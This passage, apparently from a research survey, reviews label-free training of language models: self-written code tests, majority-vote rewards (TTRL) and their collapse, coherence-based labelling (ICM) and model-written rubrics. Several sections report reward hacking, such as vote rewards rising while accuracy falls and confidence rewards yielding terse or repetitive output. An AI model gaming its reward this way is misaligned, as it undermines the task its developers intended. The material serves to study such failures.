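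The filter then groups the programs as CodeT does, but it multiplies the number of tests passed by the square root of the group's size, so extra members count for less. It uses a program from the highest-scoring group in place of the missing reference solution and discards every test that this program fails. The filter keeps 89% to 96% of the valid tests, and line coverage falls by at most two points.

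This is a large improvement, but it does not extend to shared errors. In the inverted median example, the wrong group scores $4\sqrt{2} \approx 5.7$ and the correct group $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.8$, so program m3 or m4 becomes the stand-in for the reference solution. It passes all four tests, so both wrong tests remain. In the table, 9% to 16% of surviving tests are invalid. For each of these, the model's program and its test agree on the wrong behaviour, since the selected program passes the test and the true reference solution fails it.

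Validity can be much lower on contest problems. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, compared two small models' expected outputs with those of three accepted solutions, using inputs on which all three solutions agreed. On 114 tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the agreed output 28% of the time, and a newer 9-billion-parameter model did so 50% of the time.

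The same study shows a weakness in the obvious repair of replacing the expected value with a trusted program's output. The program may return something even for an input that the task forbids. When the researchers used one accepted program as the authority, mutating the test inputs seemed to add about 12 points to the share of faults caught. The gain fell to about 2 points after they removed inputs on which other accepted programs failed or gave a different answer. Two reviewers examined a sample of such inputs and agreed that about 94% were invalid.

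Taherkhani and colleagues also sorted 100 invalid tests by cause. Misunderstood logic accounted for 15, misread edge cases for 12 and wrong library calls for 19. The largest group, 28 tests, checked for behaviour that the task had never requested, and another 12 came from unclear or incomplete descriptions. Better reasoning might have prevented many of these errors, but a model can only guess at what the description leaves out.

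### Giving the tester a specification

Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, tested what happens when the test writer has less to guess. For each task, they wrote a full specification and a short request that left out real edge cases. Two Claude models wrote 48 programs for eight tasks from the short requests alone, and 30 had bugs. The tester was always Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote the same number of tests in each main condition.

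The tests caught all 30 buggy programs when the specification was split into rules and each rule had its own test. They caught 18 when the tester had only the short request and an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases. The content of the specification mattered far more than its layout. A tester that received it as an ordinary paragraph caught 27, while one that had to plan its own cases from the short request caught 2. Without the specification or the edge-case instruction, doubling the number of tests raised the count from 0 to 3.

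The specification also prevented false alarms. On three further tasks, tests written without it rejected correct code in 33% of checks, compared with none for tests written from it. One task was to convert a positive integer to a spreadsheet column name. In all three attempts, the tester without the specification tried 0 and assumed that the function should raise an error, although the specification didn't define a result for 0 and the reference solution returned an empty string. A vote among the three attempts would have confirmed the invented requirement.

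Haeri and Ghelichi chose tasks whose requests hid edge cases, so their results are not a fair measure of how much a specification improves testing in general. On eight tasks where the difficulty lay in the algorithm, the models made no errors in 45 valid programs, so the tests had no bugs to catch. The benefit also depends on the quality of the specification. When the researchers removed the validation rules, the number of buggy programs caught fell from 30 to 6. When they added a wrong rule that described the buggy behavior as correct, the tests still caught all 30, but 15 of 87 tests had wrong expected values.

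The specification gave the tester information that the programmer did not have. Rules that a model derived from the short request alone recovered only part of the benefit, because they restated the obvious cases and missed the unstated ones. Some of the bugs therefore arose because the programmer guessed wrong about what the task's author wanted, and a tester who had read only the same request would also have had to guess.

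### Reward that execution cannot reveal

*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* puts this limit into mathematical form. Let $r(c,t)$ be the true reward for writing program $c$ and test suite $t$. It is 1 if the program passes the true tests and 0 otherwise. The analysis splits this reward into two parts:

$$r(c,t) = r_{\text{obs}}(c,t) + r_{\text{hid}}(c,t)$$

The observable part $r_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of self-written test cases that the program passes, which anyone can measure by running the code. The hidden part $r_{\text{hid}}$ is the true reward minus this share. In the inverted median example, m3 with v3 has an observable reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, so its hidden part is −1. m1 with v3 has an observable reward of 0 and a true reward of 1, so its hidden part is +1. Minimax selection relies on the observable part, so it ranks the two responses in the wrong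 order.

In that example, the description determines the answer, and a better model would get it right. Now suppose the task is only to return "the middle value" of a list. For `[1,2,3,4]`, the user might want 2, 3 or 2.5 (Python's statistics module has a separate function for each). Running the programs shows what each one returns, but not which value the user wanted.

The analysis applies the split to backprompting, in which a model writes a program and tests, receives the results and tries again. It treats the model as a Thompson sampler, a strategy that picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. Regret is the reward lost by not choosing the best option from the start. If $x_n$ is the program and test suite from round $n$ and $x^*$ is the best possible choice, the total expected regret over $T$ rounds satisfies

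$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{T} \big(r(x^*) - r(x_n)\big)\right] \le \beta\sqrt{T\,\Gamma_T} + T\Delta$$

Here $\Gamma_T$ measures the accumulated uncertainty about the observable part, and $\beta$ depends on the number of possible choices. The first term covers what the model can learn from running code, such as how a library behaves. If $\Gamma_T$ levels off, this term grows with the square root of $T$, so its average per round shrinks towards zero. After a hundred rounds, that average is a tenth of what the same formula gives for one round.

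The second term adds $\Delta$, the irreducible regret, in every round, and more rounds of self-testing do not reduce $\Delta$. It is the expected loss of a model that has all the information execution can provide but still has to guess what the user wants.

The bound is best read qualitatively, for two reasons. Language models only approximate Thompson sampling, as the paper acknowledges. The theorem also assumes that the two parts of the reward are independent, which is hard to reconcile with defining the hidden part as whatever the observable part gets wrong. The argument for $\Delta$ itself is simpler. If two users would give the same description but want different programs, a model cannot learn from any test result which user it is serving.

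### The size of the gap

To estimate $\Delta$, the researchers ran the loop with the true tests and again with the model's own tests, and compared the final scores. The table shows the results for Qwen3-235B, in per cent:

| Benchmark | First attempt, own tests | Ten rounds, own tests | Ten rounds, true tests | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBenchHard | 33.4 | 33.1 | 63.8 | 30.68 |
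| QiskitHumanEvalSim | 53.0 | 56.2 | 72.3 | 16.08 |
| LeetCodeDataset | 24.7 | 72.1 | 72.1 | about 0 |

On LeetCode, the model's own tests were as useful as the true ones and nearly tripled the score. On the hard part of BigCodeBench, ten rounds of self-testing brought no improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, the gap was 5.26 points for a different model, MiniMax M2.7, which could interact with the codebase up to 250 times. Descriptions of real software issues, together with the surrounding code, seem to specify the task more completely than the short BigCodeBench descriptions do.

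The gaps reflect more than missing information. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1 gained almost nothing from their own tests but improved with the true ones. Because the descriptions were the same, part of their gap must come from poor test writing. The runs with true tests were also scored on the same tests that provided the feedback, so the model could learn the demands of those particular tests, reasonable or not. For example, only such feedback could reveal the unmentioned function name that the SWE-bench test imported.

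Another result in the paper shows that part of the Qiskit gap is reducible. The same model scored 63.2% when it wrote ten independent programs and test suites and MaxPass with partial credit picked the winner. That is 7 points above the result of ten rounds of revision, which also used only self-written tests. Almost half of the supposedly irreducible 16 points therefore came from the way the loop used its tests. The same selection method reached only 35.4% on the hard part of BigCodeBench, recovering about 2 of the 31 points, so the case for a real limit is much stronger there.

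### Examples and disagreement

LeetCode puzzles usually come with sample inputs and outputs, and the researchers attribute the small gap on that benchmark to these examples, which rule out some interpretations of a task. If the request for "the middle value" includes the example that `[1,2,3,4]` gives 2.5, programs that return 2 or 3 are wrong, and the model has at least one expected value it did not have to invent.

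To test this explanation, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro add a plain-language account of the hidden test to each Qiskit task, including input-output examples where the test contained them. With these additions, ten rounds of self-testing improved the score by 7.13 points over the first round, compared with 3.21 points with the original descriptions. This supports the explanation, but the extra text came from the true tests. A developer without trusted tests would have to get such examples from the person who wants the program.

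It would be useful to know which tasks need that effort. The paper proposes estimating $\Delta$ from disagreement among the programs the model produces in its last rounds. Suppose the model's remaining uncertainty matches the real range of what users might want. The program that the user wants is then like one more draw from the model's own final programs, and the chance that a final program is correct equals the chance that two of them behave alike:

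$$\Delta = 1 - P(\text{two final programs behave alike})$$

If the model keeps switching between 2, 3 and 2.5 after ten rounds of testing, execution has not settled the question, and the user should decide. The estimate from the last three rounds was 27.07 points on the hard part of BigCodeBench and 11.66 on Qiskit, against measured gaps of 30.68 and 16.08. The researchers left out LeetCode because the model was still improving there after ten rounds. Their LeetCode figures imply an estimate of about 11 points, although the measured gap was close to zero. The estimator therefore cannot yet distinguish a vague task from one that the model has not finished working on.

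Both published estimates are too low, as one would expect if the final programs share some errors. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, prove what disagreement can establish without any assumption that the model's uncertainty is accurate. When two programs return different outputs for the same input and only one output is correct, at least one program is wrong. The probability of disagreement is therefore at most twice the probability of error:

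$$P(\text{two programs disagree}) \le 2\,P(\text{a program is wrong})$$

The error rate is therefore at least half the rate of disagreement. In the inverted median example, two programs drawn at random with replacement disagree on an even-length list half the time, so at least 25% of the programs must be wrong on such lists. The true figure is 50%. Disagreement is a sign that the label is doubtful, though it does not identify the wrong programs, and minimax selection does not use this information.

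In experiments with 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP, Valentin and colleagues found disagreement among the sampled programs on about two-thirds of the tasks where a model made errors, with no false alarms. Increasing the sample from 10 to 50 programs per task raised the detection rate by 8 percentage points. The method misses a task when all the sampled programs make the same mistake. For example, if all four median programs returned the upper middle value, they would always agree and all be wrong on lists of even length.

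## Agreement as the only evidence

Many questions have a definite answer but no tests to run. If a mathematics problem has no answer key, a model can still write many solutions, and a computer can compare their final answers. The pass matrix then reduces to a count of how many solutions give each answer. Of the selection rules for code, only those that look for programs with matching behaviour, such as MBR-EXEC, still apply. They depend on correct solutions giving the same answer while wrong ones give different answers, and no test can expose a mistake that many solutions share.

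### Preference pairs from votes

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, turn the votes into preference pairs. The model writes $k$ solutions to a problem, and $V(y)$ counts the solutions whose final answer matches that of solution $y$. The chosen response is a solution with the most common answer, and the rejected response is one with the rarest. A problem yields a pair only if the most common answer reaches a threshold, usually half the votes. Each pair then gets a weight,

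$$w = \frac{V(y_w) - V(y_l)}{k}$$

which multiplies the training loss. The loss combines DPO with a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen solution.

Suppose eight solutions give the answer 18 five times, 20 twice and 12 once. One of the five becomes the chosen response, the solution ending in 12 becomes the rejected one, and the weight is (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. The votes are the same whichever of the three answers is right. If it is 18, the label is correct. If it is 20, both responses are wrong, and if it is 12, the label is backwards.

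Prasad and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for two rounds, using the latest model to write the solutions for each. The table gives accuracy in per cent on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). "Vote" means the most common of eight answers.

| Training | GSM8K, one answer | GSM8K, vote | MATH, one answer | MATH, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 51.8 | 14.5 | 18.2 |
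| Pairs ranked by an outside reward model | 50.1 | 61.3 | 18.1 | 22.6 |
| Imitating majority answers | 56.7 | 62.6 | 17.0 | 20.2 |
| Pairs from votes | 63.9 | 71.1 | 19.7 | 24.6 |
| Pairs from true answers | 64.3 | 72.6 | 20.3 | 26.9 |

When each model gave a single answer, the model trained on preference pairs labeled by vote scored within a point of the one trained on pairs labeled with true answers. The vote-trained model's single answers were also more accurate than the original model's votes, so it learned to do more than reproduce those votes.

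A stricter threshold gives better labels but fewer of them. On MATH, raising the threshold from 10% to 70% of the votes widened the accuracy gap between chosen and rejected responses from 18 to 68 points, but cut the number of pairs from 6,700 to about 700. The trained model did best at a threshold of 50%, with a gap of 57 points and 1,800 pairs. The gap for DSTC's pairs was about 35 points, though the tasks and models differ too much for a close comparison.

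Votes also work best on problems that the model can nearly solve. Only about 600 of the 6,700 original MATH problems produced pairs in the first round, and the rest of the pairs came from new problems that a model wrote. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, two rounds raised the score from 40.0% to 58.2% on easy puzzles but only from 0.4% to 2.5% on hard ones.

The method still uses some labels. Prasad and colleagues set aside roughly 800 problems with known answers from each mathematics dataset and used them to choose the threshold and to decide which saved copy of the model to keep. The second use matters because a developer with known answers can stop training before it starts to harm the model.

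### The vote as a reward

Test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, uses the vote as a reward. The model writes several solutions to a problem, every solution with the most common answer earns 1, and every other solution earns 0. The model then updates and votes again. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what this reward does to a model. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

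They begin with the aim that also underlies DPO, a high reward with a price $\beta$ on drift. Solving the earlier DPO equation for the best model gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

With a reward of 1 or 0, the exponential takes only two values. It is $e^{1/\beta}$ for solutions that end in the majority answer and 1 for the rest. Let $p$ be the total probability that the reference model gives to solutions with the majority answer. After a full update, this probability becomes

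$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta = 1$ and that answer starts with probability 0.40, three updates raise it to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. The formula has no term for correctness, so the probability rises by the same amount whether the majority answer is right or wrong. He et al. call this effect sharpening.

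They prove that the probability of the majority answer converges to 1. In the limit, the model writes only solutions that end in that answer, in the same proportions as before training. The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The majority answer never changes during training. This is plausible with many votes per problem, but with eight votes and two popular answers the majority can switch by chance.
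- Every update makes real progress. The main text asks only that the probability rise at each step, which would allow it to level off below 1. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger condition, that each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the best model.

The shortfall from 1 is eventually multiplied by $e^{-1/\beta}$ each round, but only if each round reaches the best model. Real updates move only part of the way toward that model, so they converge more slowly.

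The repeated steps also require the reference to be reset to the latest model each round. With a frozen reference and $\beta = 1$, the probability in the example would stop at 0.64. Most of He and colleagues' experiments have no penalty for drift. The derivation therefore predicts the direction of training better than its speed.

The direction matches the experimental results. Training ran on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 votes per step, and the majority answer never changed. Its probability started between 7% and 15% and exceeded 98% after 50 steps.

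If every problem behaved like this, the model's final accuracy would equal the accuracy of its first majority vote. That is usually higher than the accuracy of a single answer, so the theorem can explain why training on votes helps at first, but not why TTRL can exceed the first vote's accuracy. He and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, without showing them the answers. After training, the smaller model's single answers were 48.9% accurate on those problems, compared with 37.3% for a vote of 1,024 answers from the original model. For the larger model, the figures were 68.1% and 50.8%.

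Some majorities must therefore have changed from wrong to right, contrary to the first assumption. The theorem treats each problem in isolation, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on one problem can change its answer to another.

### Accuracy rises and then falls

Influence between problems can also do harm. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction training, on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using votes as the reward in one run and the true answers in another. On three competition benchmarks, training on votes at first matched or beat training on true answers. Then accuracy fell while the vote reward kept rising, a clear case of reward hacking. It is also a severe case of selector drift, because the vote is a fixed rule applied to a changing model.

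They varied the randomness of sampling, the batch size, the penalty for drift and the number of votes. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. The model collapsed sooner with more votes, within 180 steps at 32 votes per problem and within 220 at 16, while with eight or fewer it remained stable for a full pass. A larger sample identifies the majority answer more reliably, which doesn't help when that answer is wrong.

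The penalty for drift delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. The sharpening formula suggests that the penalty was too weak to restrain the model much. He et al. set $\beta$ to 0.005, and at that value a full update would multiply the odds of the majority answer by $e^{200}$.

Rewarding confidence also failed. When the reward was the probability of the whole solution, the model wrote very short solutions, because every extra word lowers that probability. When the reward was low average uncertainty per word, the model repeated itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

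He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, using its average confidence in its own words as the reward instead of a vote. For 22 problems, training raised the model's confidence in its most likely answer without changing whether that answer was correct. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

In runs of 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. Across three repetitions, every run with 512 problems collapsed and none with 32 did.

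Training on a small set did no harm even when the votes were wrong. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. Training made the model more confident in those wrong answers, yet its scores on two competition benchmarks rose. This weakens the case for votes as evidence, because if a model improves when nearly all its labels are wrong, some of the early gain must come from something other than the labels. One explanation, which He and colleagues cite from earlier work, is that models first learn to format their answers correctly.

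How soon a model collapses also depends on the starting model. A Llama base model collapsed by step 40 and a Qwen2.5 base model by step 200, while a Qwen model already trained on worked solutions stayed accurate throughout. Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The largest models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, so the timing for frontier models is unknown.

A developer could stop training early, but the vote reward rises throughout, so it doesn't show when to stop. He et al. propose recording the step at which a model collapses to predict, with little compute, how much the model would gain from training on true answers. Across seven models, later collapse was associated with larger gains. They describe the measure as needing no true labels, but they define collapse as the point where "reward accuracy" drops below 1%, and they calculate reward accuracy by comparing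 the vote rewards with rewards based on the true answers.

### Why more problems can make it worse

He et al. attribute the safety of small datasets to local overfitting. With 32 problems, the model can memorise its answers without changing much else. After 600 steps, it had drifted about half as far from its starting point as it did with 512 problems. Ding (2026) gives a more specific explanation in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* and uses it to derive a critical number of problems.

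In Ding's model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, + and −, and the probability of + is $p = \sigma(z)$. The model samples three answers and rewards the majority. On average, an update then moves $z$ in proportion to

$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is positive when + is ahead and negative when − is ahead, so a problem on its own sharpens towards the answer it already favours. To connect the problems, Ding writes $z_i = u_i + \lambda v$, where $u_i$ belongs to problem $i$ alone, all problems share $v$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the connection. In a language model, $v$ could stand for a preference for short answers, a certain format or a favourite number. The average change in $z_i$ is

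$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2 \langle F\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average over all problems. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, because each problem gets only its share of the training. The second doesn't, because every problem pushes on $v$.

Suppose + is more likely on half the problems and − is more likely on the other half, so their effects on $v$ cancel. Random noise then tilts $v$ slightly towards +. Among problems where the probability of + is between about 21% and 79%, those where + is more likely now affect $v$ more strongly and those where − is more likely affect it less, so the tilt grows. Once the probabilities move outside that range, the problems counteract the tilt.

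The outcome depends on whether the problems make up their minds before the tilt overwhelms them. With more problems, each one takes longer to decide and the tilt has more time to grow. The critical number is roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\big[F^\star/F(a)\big]}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial tilt, $a$ is the size of $z$ at the start for every problem, and $F^\star \approx 0.096$ is the largest value that $F$ can take. Above this number, every problem ends with the same answer. Ding cites earlier experiments in which language models did reach that extreme and gave one answer to everything.

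Simulations with random sampling agree with the formula. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a starting preference of 62% to 38%, the critical number was about 536, and above it accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. Doubling $\lambda$ cut the critical number by a factor of nearly five. The value 536 is close to the range He and colleagues found, but this proves little because Ding chose $\lambda$ freely and did not measure it in a language model.

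Ding also trained a small network to decide which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum. After brief training with labels, the network trained on its own votes, and it collapsed more often when there were more problems. Ding then built a version that outputs the difference between its results for the original input and for the input with the two groups swapped. This cancels anything that shifts all answers the same way, and this version never collapsed. When Ding added a shared shift back in, collapse returned, and a strong enough shift made it almost certain. This is good evidence that a shared direction causes the failure in that network.

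The theory was less successful at predicting which runs would fail. Forecasts based on the network before it began learning from its own votes were right 71% of the time, no better than always predicting collapse. For one network, the theory predicted stability because almost no problem was undecided at the start, but 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Such errors occur partly because the connections between problems change as a real network learns, while the formula keeps them fixed.

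A reward for keeping + and − in balance stopped the network from giving the same answer to every input. Accuracy still fell to chance, because the network learned a different rule that was balanced but unrelated to the sums.

Ding did not test any pretrained language model. It is also unclear how well a theory with two possible answers represents mathematics, where nearly every problem has a different answer, although Ding extends the theory to more than two. The theory predicts that more votes per problem will raise the critical number somewhat, whereas He and colleagues saw collapse come sooner with more votes. Both could be true, since a dataset far above the critical number will fail anyway and the number of votes may affect only how quickly it fails. No experiment has checked this.

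### Agreement across different questions

Voting works only when a computer can match the answers, so it can't rank two essays. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) avoids this limit by looking for agreement among labels for different questions. Its results are the best evidence that agreement can replace human labels, even for preferences.

Their method, internal coherence maximization or ICM, turns each example into a claim to mark true or false. For preference data the claim is that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B. A good set of labels should make each label easy to guess from the others. To measure this, ICM shows a pretrained model all the other labelled examples and records the probability it gives to the remaining label. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

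$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

where $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims. Two compare how harmless lying and honesty are, one favouring each, and two do the same for cheating on unit tests and writing correct code. Only four labellings avoid contradictions. The one that favours both honesty and correct code scores highest, because a pretrained model readily groups the two as examples of one idea.

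ICM cannot try every labelling of thousands of examples, so it searches step by step. It starts with about eight randomly labelled examples, then picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less often as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the labels. The table gives test accuracy in per cent:

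| Task | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution correct? | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true? | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca: which response is better? | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Blog posts: which author is male? | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

The reference labels are the true labels, except on Alpaca, where each comes from a single human annotator. The Alpaca test labels are majority votes of four annotators. A model trained without human preference labels predicted these votes slightly better than one trained on individual judgements. On the blog posts, people were right only about 60% of the time.

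Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a second assistant with a reward model built on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two scored about the same on average, but the ICM version did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they measure agreement with the company's existing standard, not users' opinions. Still, the experiment used a leading model of its time and a realistic training run.

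ICM avoids the feedback loop that ruins majority-vote training, in which the model's changing answers become its new labels. In ICM, a frozen model produces the labels once, and the reward model stays fixed while the assistant learns. The assistant can still exploit mistakes in the reward model.

The labels contain more information than their accuracy suggests. Wen and colleagues made a second set of labels with the same accuracy but random errors, and this set worked less well. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used coherence to infer the values of different kinds of people, and similarly found that more coherent examples generalised substantially better at equal accuracy.

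The human input to ICM comes from pretraining. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats the pretrained model as a prior, a set of expectations formed before seeing the task, and shows that the most coherent labels have the shortest description under that prior. It therefore calls the whole process, including pretraining, semi-supervised. If this account is right, ICM should work for ideas familiar from human writing and fail for others.

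### When coherent labels follow the wrong idea

Later tests suggest that ICM owes part of its success to a weak baseline. Without training or examples, the pretrained models often did no better than chance, perhaps because they did not recognize the form of the task. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues gave such models examples with random labels, which recovered 53% to 93% of the accuracy gap between no examples and many correctly labelled ones. If correct examples raised accuracy from 50% to 80%, random ones would raise it to between 66% and 78%, and only the rest of the gain would require good labels.

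The original tasks were also favourable because the examples differed most obviously in truth or quality. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder datasets in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used several methods that read a model's internal activity and, in place of ICM, a method that needs less compute and repeatedly relabels examples using its previous labels. The labels from this relabelling method had been similar in accuracy to ICM's.

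In one test, each GSM8K problem came with a note saying that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. In another test, the models had to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly every method produced labels that were coherent but matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

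Rare failures also caused problems. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods to separate safe computer commands from malicious ones, using training sets in which 99% or 100% of the examples were safe. They measured how often each method ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one; chance would give 50%. No method trained on these examples exceeded 75%. A method trained on labelled examples of a much easier task reached 87% with the larger of two models but only 67% with the smaller.

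The last test mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions, which have no agreed truth value. The methods were about equally confident about both, although a good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions. For tasks without an agreed answer, a developer would therefore get confident labels with no warning that people disagree. Canavan and colleagues point out that such failures can go unnoticed, since developers need these methods most when they have no true labels to check against.

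Wen and colleagues report that on Alpaca, the search almost always gave every example the same label if it did not penalise contradictions. This makes each label easy to guess but useless to the developer. Anthropic also reports that ICM does not work with long inputs, because many examples have to fit into the prompt at once.

In the clearest failure, which was deliberate, Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. The model's concept of a good poem did not favor mentions of the sun, so no amount of agreement could have revealed the preference, though a single written sentence could have stated it.

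## Model-written criteria in place of tests

For tasks with no agreed answer, developers can state what they want in a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions the sun". A language model, called the judge, decides whether each response meets each criterion. Its verdicts form a table like the pass matrix, with responses as rows and criteria as columns. A language model usually writes the criteria too, because a useful rubric has to fit its prompt and a training set may contain tens of thousands of prompts.

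### Minimax selection on a rubric

This constructed example shows how minimax selection would apply to such a table. A user asks how to keep tomato plants healthy, and a model writes four answers. Answers a1 and a4 are brief and accurate. Answer a2 is longer, also accurate, and hedged where the advice depends on the climate. Answer a3 is padded and confident, and contains a false claim about fertiliser that the judge misses.

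| | Answers the question | Thorough | Authoritative | No false fact | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1: brief, accurate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| a2: accurate, hedged | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| a3: padded, one false claim | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (wrong) | 4 |
| a4: brief, accurate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Answers meeting it** | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | |

Answer a3 meets all four criteria and becomes the chosen answer. Only a3 counts as authoritative, so "authoritative" is the hardest criterion it meets and takes the place of the chosen test. Every answer meets the first and last criteria, so "thorough" is the easiest criterion that some answer fails. Answers a1 and a4 both fail it and tie, so one of them becomes the rejected answer. The model then learns to prefer a padded answer with a false claim to a brief, accurate one.

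This happened because the judge gave one wrong verdict, missing the false claim in a3. If the judge had noticed it, a3 would have been the only answer to fail "no false fact". That criterion would have replaced "thorough" in choosing the rejected answer, and a3 would have been rejected. Answers a2 and a3 would have tied for the most criteria met, so the pair would have been right if the tie went to a2.

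DSTC runs each program against its test, so the pass or fail result is correct even if the test itself is wrong. With a rubric, whether a response meets a criterion is a judge's opinion, so both the criterion and the verdict can be wrong.

The table also lacks the link between correct programs and correct tests that the median example had. An accurate answer can fail the "authoritative" criterion without being at fault, and a false answer can meet it. Agreement between rows does not help much either, because two answers can meet the same criteria and still give opposite advice. Under CodeT, the two brief answers have identical rows and score 2 × 2 = 4, the same as a3 at 1 × 4.

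### The case for criteria

Rubrics can still improve training. A judge that gives one overall verdict mixes many qualities together, and *Rubric Curriculum RL*, a method from 2026, comes with a short argument for why this matters. Let $\Delta_m$ be the difference between two responses on criterion $m$, and $\alpha_m$ the weight of that criterion in the judge's overall impression. As *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) sets it out, the overall verdict depends on

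$$\alpha_m \Delta_m + Z_m$$

where $Z_m$ is the contribution of all the other criteria. The model in training sees only the verdict and cannot tell which part produced it. A judge that compares the responses on criterion $m$ alone removes $Z_m$. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a developer can work out a preference from the verdicts on each criterion, but cannot recover the verdicts from the preference.

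Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested rubrics as a reward for reinforcement learning. A strong model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually after seeing a reference answer. One version of the reward is a weighted form of the row sum that MaxPass uses:

$$\text{reward}_j = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, r_{jk}}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $r_{jk}$ is the verdict on response $j$ under criterion $k$, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. In the other version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. This version did better overall, so much of the benefit may come from telling the judge what to look for, whether or not it grades the criteria separately.

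The table shows results on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. All the rubric runs used the single-score version.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall score, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
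| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

The rubric written without a reference answer comes closest to working without labels, and it beat unaided scoring by about 8 points. It beat scoring with a reference answer by only 0.3 points, too little to support the claim by Gunjal and colleagues that even their weakest rubric method is significantly better. A fixed list of general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

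In the main experiments, the relative gain over unaided scoring was up to 31% on HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training rewards and the benchmark grades, so some of that gain could come from learning to score well with this particular grader. GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with an answer key, avoids that problem, but the relative gain there was much smaller, at up to 7%.

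Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, compared separate and joint verdicts more directly, using one model as the training judge and another to grade the benchmarks. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on separate verdicts for each checklist item, and another on joint verdicts covering the whole checklist. On Arena-Hard, a test of general chat, the model scored 42.4% before this training, 49.2% after training on separate verdicts and 44.2% after training on joint ones. On AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following, the separate and joint versions scored 55.4% and 55.3%, and the joint version was slightly ahead after a correction for length. Training on separate verdicts also concentrated on whichever item the model handled worst, so the separate verdicts may not explain that version's whole lead on Arena-Hard.

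Comparing responses also seems to work better than grading each one alone. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu et al., 2026) used a judge to compare every pair among eight responses under each criterion, and recorded each response's share of wins. The trained model averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks, against 57.9 when the same method started from separate grades. But again, the judge used in training also graded the benchmarks.

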